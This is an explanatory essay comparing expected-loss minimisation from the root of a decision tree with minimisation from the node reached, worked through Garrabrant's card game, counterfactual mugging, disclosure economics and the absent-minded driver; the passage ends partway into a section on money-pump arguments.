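# Should an agent minimise expected loss from the root of a decision tree or from the node it has reached?

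## The card game and the two ways of scoring a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. When outcomes are measured as losses, the standard advice is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, which is the average of its possible losses weighted by their probabilities. This advice is ambiguous when the agent has already learned something before it chooses. The agent can average over everything that could have happened from the start, using the probabilities it had then, or only over what can still happen given what it now knows. The two calculations usually lead to the same choice, because what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose usually doesn't affect its losses. In 2018 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a small card game in which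 it does affect them, and the two calculations lead to different choices.

### The rules

Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High. This version of the game comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. Garrabrant's original has the same rules but calls the players A and B.

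Alice wants p to be small. If Bob is certain that the card is Low, she loses nothing; if he is certain that it is High, she loses a dollar; and if he thinks the two are equally likely (p = 1/2), she loses 25 cents.

The rest of the set-up rules out the easy answers. Alice plays only once, so she cannot build a reputation with Bob or benefit in a later round from hiding her card now. Bob is not looking for a deal with her, and he sits in another room, where he cannot see her face. But he is very good at reasoning about her. If Alice is someone who shows Low cards, Bob knows this without having watched her play. Alice now sees that her card is Low and must decide whether to show it.

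Bob's own losses look like a complication, but their only job is to make him honest. Suppose he believes that the card is High with probability q, and is wondering what to announce. With probability q he will lose (1 − p)² and with probability 1 − q he will lose p², so his expected loss from announcing p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2qp + q.

The slope of this expression in p is 2p − 2q, which is zero only where p = q, and the curve bends upward everywhere, so Bob does best by announcing q. The expression can also be written as (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is a loss Bob cannot avoid, because he does not know the card, and the first is the extra loss he expects if he announces anything other than q. Statisticians call a penalty a strictly proper scoring rule if only an honest forecast minimises its expected value. Bob's is the quadratic or Brier score, which Waghmare and Ziegel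 (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace to a 1950 paper by Brier, the first to look for a rule that a forecaster could not exploit by being dishonest. Bob will therefore announce what he believes, and Alice does not need to guess at his motives.

### Four policies and what they cost

A decision tree is a diagram of the game in the order of play. Its root is the start of the game, before any move. The first move is a random deal of the card, which splits the tree into a High branch and a Low branch. On each branch Alice reaches a node, a point where she must choose, knowing what she has observed so far. Her prior is the set of probabilities she uses at the root, before she has seen anything, and here it is one half for each card. Once she sees a Low card, she can rule out the High branch, which is then called an unrealised branch.

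A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does at each node it might reach. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, 2015) uses the word in this sense, for a map from observations to actions. Game theorists call the same thing a strategy. The number of strategies grows quickly. The Kellogg School of Management's *Decs 452 Week 2 slides* list sixteen for one player in a small betting game, who may face four situations with two options in each. Alice has two nodes with two options at each, so she has four policies if she doesn't randomise.

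| Alice's policy | Bob's belief when he sees no card | Her loss if Low | Her loss if High | Expected loss from the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hide | 1/2 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show Low, hide High | 1 | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Hide Low, show High | 0 | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Always show | (never arises) | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

Every policy except always hiding lets Bob work out the card whether it is High or Low, so Alice loses nothing half the time and a dollar the other half. This includes the tempting policy of showing a Low card and hiding a High one. Bob knows that Alice follows it, so when she hides her card he infers that it is High, and as Demski and Garrabrant remark, she might as well have shown it. If she instead hides Low and shows High, Bob infers that a hidden card is Low, and her expected loss is the same.

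Judged from the root, always hiding is best, with half the expected loss of any other policy. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that before the game Alice would want to make a visible commitment not to reveal her card. A commitment is a step taken in advance that fixes a later choice or attaches a penalty to changing it. But as Garrabrant poses the game, Alice chooses when she already holds the card and is free to reveal or hide it.

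### Holding the low card

If she shows the card, Bob sees that it is Low and says 0, so she loses nothing, which is the best possible outcome for her. If she hides it, and Bob correctly believes that she always hides her card, he says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. The dollar she might have lost with a High card no longer counts, because her card is Low.

The figure of 25 cents depends on what Bob expects Alice to do. If he expected her to show Low cards, he would take a hidden card to be High, and hiding a Low one would cost her a dollar. If he expected her to show High cards and hide Low ones, hiding a Low one would cost nothing. Showing a Low card costs nothing in any of these cases, so Alice can tell that hiding it is never better, even without knowing what Bob expects. She has no such reason to show a High card, since showing it costs a full dollar and hiding it can never cost more. The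 two ways of scoring therefore disagree only at the Low node.

The policy that minimises expected loss from the root has Alice hide a Low card, but once she holds one, hiding it has a higher expected loss than showing it.

On the root view, an agent should follow, at every node, the policy with the lowest expected loss from the root, so Alice hides the card and pays her 25 cents. On the node view, an agent should take the action with the lowest expected loss given everything it now knows, so she shows the card.

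Garrabrant also compares the game to an official who will neither confirm nor deny a report. This answer protects a secret only if officials with nothing to hide give it too, though people tend to assume that only someone with an important secret would. If officials with nothing to hide always said so, a refusal to answer would amount to a confession. Alice with a Low card is in the same position as an official with nothing to hide.

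### Why hiding wins from the root

The result also holds when the odds are not even and when Alice has more than four policies to choose from. Let h be the prior probability that the card is High. At the root, Bob's eventual belief is uncertain, because it depends on the card and on what Alice does with it, but its average is always h. In each situation Bob can be in (he sees a Low card, he sees a High card, he sees nothing), his belief is the share of High cards among all the deals that would have put him there. Averaging those shares, weighted by how often each situation comes up, gives the share of High cards overall, which is h. With even odds, for example, Bob's average belief is 1/2 whether Alice shows Low and hides High, which leaves him at 0 half the time and at 1 half the time, or always hides the card, which leaves him at 1/2 every time.

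Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, a study of how one party can influence another by choosing what information to generate, call a distribution of beliefs "Bayes plausible" if it has this property, and prove that rational updating places no other restriction on it. Alice cannot push Bob's average belief down, then, however clever her policy. All she can do is spread it out. And she loses the square of his belief, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

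expected loss from the root = h² + (variance of Bob's belief).

She can't control the first term. The second is positive if Bob's belief ever moves and zero otherwise, so revealing anything raises her expected loss. If she always hides, she loses h². If she reveals everything, however she does it, Bob's belief is always 0 or 1, its variance is h(1 − h), and her expected loss is h. When half the cards are High, she loses 25 cents by always hiding and an average of 50 cents by revealing everything. If only one card in ten were High, those losses would be 1 cent and 10 cents.

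Secrecy helps Alice because her loss is squared. If she lost p dollars instead of p², her expected loss from the root would be h under every policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the general result: revealing nothing is best for the sender of information when the sender's payoff is a concave function of the receiver's belief (one that curves downward, as −p² does), and revealing everything is best when it is convex. In their leading example, the payoff is neither concave nor convex. A prosecutor wants a conviction from a judge who initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and convicts if it reaches one half. With no evidence, she always acquits. The prosecutor's best investigation clears four in seven innocent defendants and flags everyone else, so the judge's probability of guilt becomes 0 in 40 per cent of cases and exactly one half in the other 60. The average is still 0.3, but she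 now convicts 60 per cent of the time. Spreading out her belief helps the prosecutor because his payoff jumps at one half, whereas Alice's loss curves upward without a jump, so spreading out the belief raises her expected loss.

In that model, the prosecutor chooses the investigation before he knows how it will turn out, and the law obliges him to report the result. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot distort or conceal information once it has come in. Alice, by contrast, sees the card first and then decides. Their theorem therefore shows which policy is best from the root, but it gives her no reason to stick to that policy when she holds a Low card, because no sender in their model makes a choice after seeing the result.

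Could she split the difference, and show a Low card only some of the time? Suppose the odds are even, and that she shows a Low card with probability r and never shows a High one. Bob then sees no card with probability 1/2 + (1 − r)/2, which is (2 − r)/2. When he sees no card, his belief that it is High is 1/2 divided by that, or 1/(2 − r). Alice loses the square of his belief whenever the card stays hidden and nothing otherwise, so her expected loss from the root is

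(2 − r)/2 × 1/(2 − r)² = 1/(2(2 − r)).

The expected loss increases with r, from 25 cents at r = 0 to 50 cents at r = 1, so always hiding is better than showing any share of the Low cards. Showing one Low card in ten raises the loss to about 26.3 cents, and showing half of them raises it to about 33.3 cents.

By the same algebra, the more likely Alice is to show a Low card, the more she saves by showing the one she holds, which makes it harder for her to keep it hidden if she scores her choice from the node. With Bob's belief at 1/(2 − r), hiding a Low card costs her 1/(2 − r)², which is 25 cents if Bob expects her never to show one, about 44 cents if he expects her to show it half the time, and close to a dollar if he expects her to show it almost always.

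### Counterfactual mugging

The card game is a variant of an older problem. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagined Omega, a being who reliably predicts people's decisions and never lies. Omega has tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and now asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would pay the $100 after tails. Nothing else depends on what you do. The problem is whether to pay.

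From the root the sum is easy. Someone who would refuse gets nothing on either side of the coin. Someone who would pay loses $100 half the time and gains $10,000 the other half:

−$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = +$4,950.

At the node you have reached, the coin has landed and you will not get the $10,000 whatever you decide, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

Nesov deliberately removed the ordinary reasons for paying. You hear of the deal only after the coin has landed, so you could not have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 to a third party unless you gave Omega its $100, which would have made paying cheaper even after tails. You will never meet Omega again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so a reader who believes in parallel worlds cannot take comfort in the thought that a copy of her is collecting the money in half of them. The remaining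 question is whether giving up $100 for a benefit that exists only on the unrealised branch can count as winning.

Demski and Garrabrant call the card game equivalent to this problem, and the parts do line up:

| | Counterfactual mugging | Card game |
|---|---|---|
| Observation at the node | Tails | Low card |
| The costly act | Pay Omega | Hide the card |
| Its cost at the node | $100 | $0.25 |
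| What the policy gains on the unrealised branch | $10,000 | $0.75 (a loss of $0.25 in place of $1) |
| Its advantage from the root | $4,950 | $0.25 |
| What links the branches | Omega's prediction | Bob's inference |

The card game and Nesov's version are equivalent only in structure. In Nesov's version, the gain on the other branch is a hundred times the loss at the node, compared with three times in the card game. You also have no choice to make after heads, whereas Alice has a choice with either card.

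Garrabrant prefers his own version because it removes the predictor's agency. A person faced with Omega can reject the hypothetical and suspect that Omega has a hidden motive. The discussion under Nesov's post supports this. One commenter invented a rival being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 only to people who would have refused Omega, so a reputation for paying could just as easily lose you money. (If you were to meet one or the other, paying would still be the better policy from the root as long as the chance of No-mega was below about one in three.) Others argued over whether someone who thinks she has met Omega should instead conclude that she has gone insane. These are reasonable replies to the story about Omega, but they do not address which branches should count.

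It is harder to reply to Bob in that way. He has no designs on Alice and wants only to state an accurate probability, as any forecaster under a proper scoring rule would. Alice's own wish to keep a High card secret ties the two branches together. Garrabrant's game still needs Bob to be right about what sort of player she is. If he said 1/2 about every hidden card regardless, she could show Low cards and hide High ones for an expected loss of 12.5 cents, and minimising expected loss would favour showing a Low card whether she calculated from the root or the node. Relying on prediction is reasonable because people do predict one another, though less well than Bob does.

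### Two theories that agree about the low card

The best-known dispute in decision theory is over what it means for an act to lead to a good result. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed what it does not cause. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good an outcome the agent can expect, given that the agent does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with two players who think exactly alike and must each decide whether to cooperate. One player's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates too, but does not cause the other to do so, which makes cooperating "auspicious but not efficacious".

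Under both theories, Alice should show the card once she has seen that it is Low. Showing it causes Bob to say 0, and her expected loss, given that the card is Low and she shows it, is zero. Choosing between the two theories therefore doesn't settle whether she should show the card, as long as both take her observation as given. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed by Wei Dai, she should hide it, because the agent chooses the policy that is best by the prior and follows it whatever she then observes.

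The dispute between root and node is about two principles that both seem reasonable but can conflict. Separability is the principle that the right choice at a node depends only on the part of the tree still reachable from it. Dynamic consistency is the property of still preferring, at each node reached, the plan preferred at the root. If Alice wants to lose as little money as she can, then before the deal she will prefer the plan of always hiding. After a Low card, dynamic consistency requires her to keep preferring that plan, but separability requires her to disregard the High branch, and without that branch she has no reason to hide.

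## When the two scores agree and when they part

Separability and dynamic consistency seldom conflict. Both sides of the dispute about Alice accept the proof that, under certain conditions, the root score and the node score lead to the same choices. They disagree about cases where those conditions fail.

### Planning ahead and deciding on the day

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) describes two ways to analyse a decision that follows an experiment. In the "normal form", the analyst lists every policy, calculates the expected loss of each from the root, and picks the policy with the lowest. In the "extensive form", the analyst updates the probabilities for each possible result of the experiment and picks the action with the lowest expected loss under those probabilities. Both methods lead to the same policy.

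The proof is short. Let θ be the state of the world, x the observation, and d(x) the action that policy d prescribes after x. Suppose that the loss depends only on the state and on the action taken after x, so that we can write it L(θ, d(x)). The expected loss from the root is then

R(d) = Σₓ Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ) L(θ, d(x)).

The product P(θ) P(x | θ) is the probability that θ and x occur together, and so is P(x) P(θ | x). Substituting the second for the first gives

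R(d) = Σₓ P(x) [ Σ_θ P(θ | x) L(θ, d(x)) ].

The square bracket is the expected loss at the node the agent reaches by observing x, so the root loss is an average of the node losses, weighted by the probability of reaching each node. The action after x appears only in the bracket for x, so the agent can minimise the whole sum by minimising each bracket separately.

Conversely, a policy that minimises expected loss from the root also prescribes the best action after every observation that has positive probability. If it did not, switching to a better action after one of those observations would lower the expected loss there without raising it after any other, and so would lower the root loss. A policy that is best from the root can still prescribe an inferior action after an observation with probability zero, because that choice does not affect the root loss.

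Take a factory where 20 pumps in every 100 are faulty. An inspection flags 16 of those 20, but also 24 of the 80 sound ones. Shipping a faulty pump costs $100, shipping a sound one costs nothing, and overhauling any pump costs $25. A flagged pump is faulty with probability 16/40, so shipping it has an expected loss of $40, and overhauling it is cheaper. An unflagged pump is faulty with probability 4/60, so shipping it has an expected loss of only $6.67. An inspector who decides pump by pump will therefore overhaul the flagged ones and ship the rest. A manager who compares whole policies before any inspection gets these figures:

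| Policy | Share of loss from flagged pumps | Share of loss from unflagged pumps | Expected loss from the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship everything | 0.4 × $40 = $16 | 0.6 × $6.67 = $4 | $20 |
| Overhaul flagged, ship unflagged | 0.4 × $25 = $10 | 0.6 × $6.67 = $4 | $14 |
| Overhaul everything | 0.4 × $25 = $10 | 0.6 × $25 = $15 | $25 |
| Ship flagged, overhaul unflagged | 0.4 × $40 = $16 | 0.6 × $25 = $15 | $31 |

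The manager picks the same policy as the inspector. What the factory does with unflagged pumps doesn't affect the cost of the flagged ones, so adding the smaller figure from each column gives the smallest total.

The agreement extends to agents who make several choices in a row. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call a strategy time consistent if, at every point it leads to, no other strategy for the rest of the problem has a higher expected payoff. They cite the well-known result that for an agent with perfect recall, who never forgets what it knew or did, a strategy is optimal from the start if and only if it is time consistent. Their model contains one agent, and chance moves whose probabilities don't depend on the agent's strategy. Bob doesn't fit that model because his announcement depends on what sort of player Alice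 is.

### The premise that fails in the card game

In the card game, the card is both the state and the observation. Let b be Bob's belief that the card is High when he sees no card. If Alice always hides, her root loss is ½b² from the Low branch plus ½b² from the High branch. This is still a weighted average of node losses, with weights she cannot change. But b appears in both terms, and it depends on what she would do with either card.

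Suppose Alice switches from hiding a Low card to showing it. The Low term falls from 12.5 cents to zero. With pumps the calculation would end there, but here b also rises from 1/2 to 1, which raises the High term from 12.5 cents to 50. The total therefore rises by 25 cents. The theorem doesn't apply because Alice's loss with a High card depends on something besides the card and what she does with it.

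This kind of dependence doesn't always make the two scores conflict. If Alice lost p dollars instead of p², every policy would have the same expected loss from the root. If she lost the square root of p, her expected loss from the root would be about 71 cents if she always hid her card and 50 cents if she showed only Low cards, so both scores would favour showing Low cards. The scores conflict only if an action adds more probability-weighted loss on other branches than it saves on its own branch.

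### Where Alice stands and what she lets vary

"Judge the policy from the root" conflates two instructions. One is about whether Alice evaluates her options before or after seeing the card. The other is about whether, when she compares policies, she treats only her own moves as changing or Bob's belief as well.

It is possible to follow one without the other. If Alice stands at the root but holds Bob's belief about a hidden card at 1/2, showing only Low cards halves her expected loss, so standing at the root does not by itself give her a reason to hide one. Here are all four combinations:

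| | Bob's belief held at 1/2 | Bob's belief follows her policy |
|---|---|---|
| Judged from the root | Show Low (12.5 cents against 25) | Hide Low (25 cents against 50) |
| Judged with the Low card in hand | Show Low (nothing against 25 cents) | Show Low (nothing against 25 cents) |

She should hide the card in only one of the four cases. Once she takes the Low card as given, it makes no difference whether Bob's belief follows her policy, because his belief then matters only on the Low branch, where her loss is zero if she shows the card.

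MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) make a similar point with diagrams in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. An ordinary causal graph has a variable for each thing that happens and arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds, for each variable, a second one for the rule that generates it. Alice's graph would have one variable for whether she shows the card, another for her policy, and an arrow from her policy to the way Bob forms his belief. An agent can then choose an action and take its observations as given, or choose a policy and leave the observations out of the calculation. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent acts as it would ideally have committed itself to act only if it both chooses a policy instead of an action and stops conditioning on what it has seen. They find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing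 a policy while still conditioning differs from choosing an action.

The example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. One box holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has put $1 million in the other if and only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the second box full. Once you see the contents, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one, under both causal and evidential decision theory. People who reason this way usually find the second box empty and average $11,000. Someone who would take only the full box averages $990,010.

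The arrow from the agent's policy to the prediction matters as much here as the move to the root. This is clearest in a case with nothing to observe. Suppose two agents run the same program in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an agent that chooses its policy from the root and counts only physical effects still defects, because altering its own policy would not physically alter its twin's. Functional decision theory also starts from the root, and differs only in having the agent choose as though it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure, which leads it to cooperate.

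The timing of the root can also affect what varies. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if Newcomb's predictor had worked from a sample of the agent's DNA at birth, causal decision theory would recommend taking both boxes when the choice is assessed from any point after the birth. Their model avoids this difficulty by stipulating a "dependence function", which specifies how the policies of others depend on the agent's.

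A dependence function need not be all or nothing, and it is worth asking how well Bob must know Alice before hiding becomes the better policy from the root. Suppose that he recognises her policy with probability k, and otherwise takes her for someone who always hides. If she shows Low cards and hides High ones, her root loss is

½ [k × 1 + (1 − k) × ¼] = 0.125 + 0.375k,

which is more than 25 cents if k is above 1/3. Randomising complicates this. If she shows a Low card with probability r, and Bob knows r whenever he recognises her policy, her root loss is

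k / (2(2 − r)) + (1 − k)(2 − r) / 8.

Always hiding is then best for Alice only if k is at least 1/2, and always showing a Low card is best if k is at most 1/5. Between those values, she does best to show some Low cards and hide the rest. Garrabrant's Bob is very good at reasoning about Alice, so k is well within the range where always hiding is best.

### Disclosure and persuasion in economics

Economists have studied both ways of playing Alice's game. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, analyse a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it or keep quiet, but cannot lie. In both, the seller ends up revealing the quality, a result economists now call unravelling.

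The process is easier to see with more cards. Suppose Alice draws one of five equally likely cards, worth 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Bob announces the value he expects, and she loses the square of his announcement in dollars. If he thought that she hid every card, he would announce 1/2 and she would lose 25 cents. She would do better to show a 0, which loses her nothing, or a 1/4, which loses her about 6 cents. But if she shows those two, a hidden card must be one of the other three, so Bob will announce 3/4 and she will lose 56 cents. She then does better to show a 1/2, which loses her 25 cents. Now a hidden card must be a 3/4 or a 1, so Bob will announce 7/8 and she will lose 77 cents. She would lose only 56 cents by showing a 3/4, so she shows that too, and Bob can be certain that a hidden card is a 1.

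At every step, Alice made the best choice for the card she held, given what Bob would infer. But her average loss rose to 37.5 cents, from the 25 cents she would have lost if she could have kept all five cards hidden. In the two-card game, the process takes one step and raises her average loss from 25 cents to 50.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's theorem implies that a sender with Alice's losses should instead reveal nothing if she can commit in advance. Being able to commit is worth the difference between the two averages to her, which is 12.5 cents with five cards and 25 cents with two.

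Economists don't usually see a dispute about rationality here. The sellers in the disclosure papers behave differently from the senders in the persuasion model because only the senders can bind themselves. In Garrabrant's question, Alice, like the sellers, has made no binding commitment, but on the root view she should behave as if she had.

### The absent-minded driver

The two scores can also differ when nobody predicts or interprets what the agent does. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a driver sitting in a bar, planning his trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, for a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, for a payoff of 1. These payoffs are gains, so higher is better. The exits look alike to him, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed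 another.

If he cannot randomise, he must either turn off at every exit, for a payoff of 0, or at none, for a payoff of 1, so he should plan to keep going. But once he reaches an exit, knowing that he planned to keep going, he assigns a probability of one half to being at each exit. Turning off now has an expected payoff of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, twice what his plan will earn. Yet he wants the same things as before, and he has learned nothing unexpected, since he was certain to reach an exit.

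Randomising helps him, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Let p be the probability that he continues at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff from the root is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3.

Now put him at an exit. Under this policy he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three. So three in every five of the exits he comes to are first exits, and Piccione and Rubinstein have him give probability 3/5 to being at the first. They then let him choose p afresh, for this exit and any exit still ahead. If he is at the first exit, his expected payoff is 4p − 3p² as before. If he is at the second, it is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p. Together these give

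(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²,

which is highest at p = 1/3. By this calculation he expects 1.8 if he switches to 1/3 and 1.6 if he stays with 2/3. But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at every exit, night after night, would average only 1, less than the 4/3 he gave up.

His new choice doesn't fit the belief he based it on. If he continues only a third of the time, he should be more confident that any exit he reaches is the first. The belief and the choice match only when he continues with probability p = 4/9, which Piccione and Rubinstein identify as the one time-consistent strategy (they state it as exiting with probability 5/9). Its average payoff is about 1.19, less than that of the root optimum. They do not recommend it, and call commitment to the best plan from the start "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They were puzzled that ordinary expected-payoff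 reasoning at the exit gives a different answer.

The theorem about pumps does not cover the driver, because the same choice takes effect at two places along his route, and the probability of reaching the second depends on that choice. Piccione and Rubinstein account for only part of this. They apply the driver's new p to what he does now and later, but keep his belief about where he is at 3/5, as if he had reached this point under a different policy.

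### Changing only the present turn

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, think that the calculation gives the driver too much control. They accept that he has different things to consider at the bar and on the road, but deny that there is any inconsistency. The driver at an intersection "can determine the action only there" (quoted in Piccione and Rubinstein 1997, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*). He decides what to do at the other exit separately, if he gets there, and should treat that decision as given.

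Suppose, then, that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, whatever he does now. If he turns off here, his expected payoff is

(3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 1.6.

If he continues and this is the first exit, he will come to the second and can expect 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 there. If this is the second, he will get 1. His expected payoff from continuing is therefore

(3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6.

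The two are equal, so he has no reason to change his plan of continuing two times in three. Piccione and Rubinstein had done the same calculation in their original paper, where they credit discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson.

This would hold for other payoffs too. Let p again be the driver's probability of continuing at an exit. Continuing at the first exit gains him 4 − 3p, the value of reaching the second exit, compared with the 0 he would get by turning off. Continuing at the second exit loses him 3, because he gets 1 instead of 4. He reaches the second exit p times, on average, for every time he reaches the first, so his net gain from continuing is proportional to (4 − 3p) − 3p, or 4 − 6p, which is the slope of his expected payoff from the root. So at any p strictly between 0 and 1, the driver can't gain by choosing differently at his current exit exactly when no small change in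 p would raise his expected payoff from the root.

A third way of reasoning at the exit appeared in the comments on Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009). One commenter let the belief move along with the choice, so that the probability of being at the first exit was always 1/(1 + p). The expected payoff is then (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at a p of about 0.53. As the commenter explained, this quantity is the wrong one to maximise, because it counts a route with two exits twice although the driver is paid only once. Here is how the various calculations compare:

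| The driver's calculation | What he takes his choice to affect | Probability of continuing | Average payoff if he always drives this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the bar | Both exits | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| At an exit, with his belief held at 3/5 | This exit and any later one | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| At an exit, adjusted until belief and choice match | This exit and any later one | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| At an exit, with his belief moving with the choice | Both exits | about 0.53 | 1.28 |
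| At an exit, changing only the present turn | This exit alone | 2/3 | 1.33 |

Whether the two scores agree can also depend on how the driver assigns probabilities. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should do this when it may face the same situation more than once and cannot tell the occasions apart. The standard example is Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and doesn't remember any earlier waking. "Thirders" count wakings and give heads a probability of 1/3, whereas "halfers" hold that she learns nothing new about the coin by waking and stay at 1/2. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the driver's paradox depends on thirder beliefs and disappears for halfers.

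The driver was certain to meet an exit, so on a halfer's reasoning he should give his three possible destinations the same probabilities on the road as he gave them in the bar. If his choice governs both exits, his expected payoff from any policy is then 4p − 3p² in both places. Piccione and Rubinstein also considered beliefs of this type and thought that the paradox remained. Their formula, though, still holds the driver's belief about which exit he has reached fixed while p changes. Under the 2/3 policy, he believes with probability 2/3 that he is at the first exit, and the best new p is 5/12.

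*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) defines both routes for any one-player game with forgetting. A causal decision theorist with thirder beliefs considers changing only the present action, while an evidential decision theorist with halfer beliefs assumes the change will apply each time the same situation comes up. The strategy that is optimal from the root passes both tests. Beyond one-player games, *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) establishes a similar equivalence for a negotiator who has lost track of how long the talks have lasted.

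The valuations can differ even when the recommended choices agree. The driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 at an exit, if he counts exits as a thirder would. Aumann, Hart and Perry's companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), uses lottery tickets to show why this needn't be a mistake. A ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car ends up at the last of the three destinations, which happens one time in four. One ticket bought at the start loses $5 on average. But a passenger who buys a ticket at every exit gains $5 on average, because he has bought two on the trips where the tickets pay off.

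A policy can pass the driver's test without being optimal. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent moves twice and forgets the first move. Going right both times is best, but a plan to go left both times also passes, because the agent gains nothing by changing only one move. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the root optimum is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as these games grow. Policies that pass the test for the present action are easier to find, because an algorithm can search for them by making small improvements.

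The repair also fails if the driver cannot randomise. If he plans always to continue, then at an exit he would rather turn off, for an expected 2 instead of 1. If he plans always to turn off, he knows that any exit he reaches is the first, and he would rather continue, expecting to turn off at the second and get home. He would therefore abandon either plan, although always continuing is the better of the two from the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this version, and see no reason why a definition of rational behaviour should assume that the driver can randomise. They also doubt that he must treat his present choice as a one-off, because if he changes his mind at this exit, he could expect to do the same in an identical situation down the road.

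Wei Dai makes the more practical objection that the driver could simply remember the best plan from the bar, or work it out again at each exit, and follow it. He would in effect do this under updateless decision theory, without ever needing a probability of being at the first exit. This works whether or not he can randomise. Dai concedes, however, that leaving out that probability makes the approach unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

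Aumann, Hart and Perry's repair does not help Alice. The driver at an exit gives some probability to each place where his choice takes effect, so he can weigh them all and reach the same answer as at the root. Alice already considers only her present action when she finds that showing a Low card is better. The loss from being someone who shows Low cards occurs only on the High branch, to which she now gives a probability of zero, unless she thinks she might be a simulation in Bob's reasoning about her.

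## The case for choosing from the node reached

Alice needs little argument to justify showing a Low card. Showing it costs her nothing, and hiding it costs 25 cents.

The usual answer is that if Alice shows Low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, so with a High card she would have lost the whole dollar. Alice can accept this, and can agree that players who show Low cards do worse on average than those who hide them. She denies only that a loss on a branch that never happened is a reason to pay 25 cents on the branch that did. Anyone who wants her to hide the card therefore has to explain why the dollar matters now that she cannot lose it.

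You could say the same to Omega after tails. You know you aren't getting the $10,000, and you still have your $100. You can refuse to pay while accepting that paying looked like a good deal before the toss, and that someone who refuses would have missed out on $10,000 after heads.

Alice's only aim in the game is to lose as little money as she can, and nobody pays anything on a branch that did not happen. Perhaps she ought to care about the Alice who might have drawn a High card, but that concern is not part of the game as described. Caring only about what actually happens doesn't seem inconsistent, and if such preferences are possible, a theory of rational choice should cover how to act on them.

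### What it means to use the evidence

The node view draws on the rule that an agent should use all its evidence, which hardly anyone questions in other contexts. Alice's evidence includes the Low card, so she leaves the High branch out of her calculation.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives an everyday example of what seems to go wrong if an agent doesn't choose from the node it has reached. A woman expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that if she must do what is best according to her prior, she will have to order the avocado.

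Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author, replied in a comment on MacAskill's critique that the policy with the best expected result under the prior is to order whichever sandwich you turn out to like. Someone who chooses from the root therefore orders the hummus, for the same reason that the factory manager overhauls only the flagged pumps.

Alice can still use what she saw on her card under the root view, because a policy can prescribe one action for a Low card and another for a High one. The node view requires a stronger rule, that her evidence should also change how much each branch counts when she compares her options. The two rules give the same advice in the sandwich and pump cases, so the success of "use all your evidence" in ordinary life is no reason to prefer the stronger one.

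### Separability as a norm

The stronger rule needs its own defence, and *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) contains the most careful recent one. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone paying for what she could have kept for free. If you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, you may pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up with B again but less money. Gustafsson uses such cases to argue that rational preferences must fit expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes.

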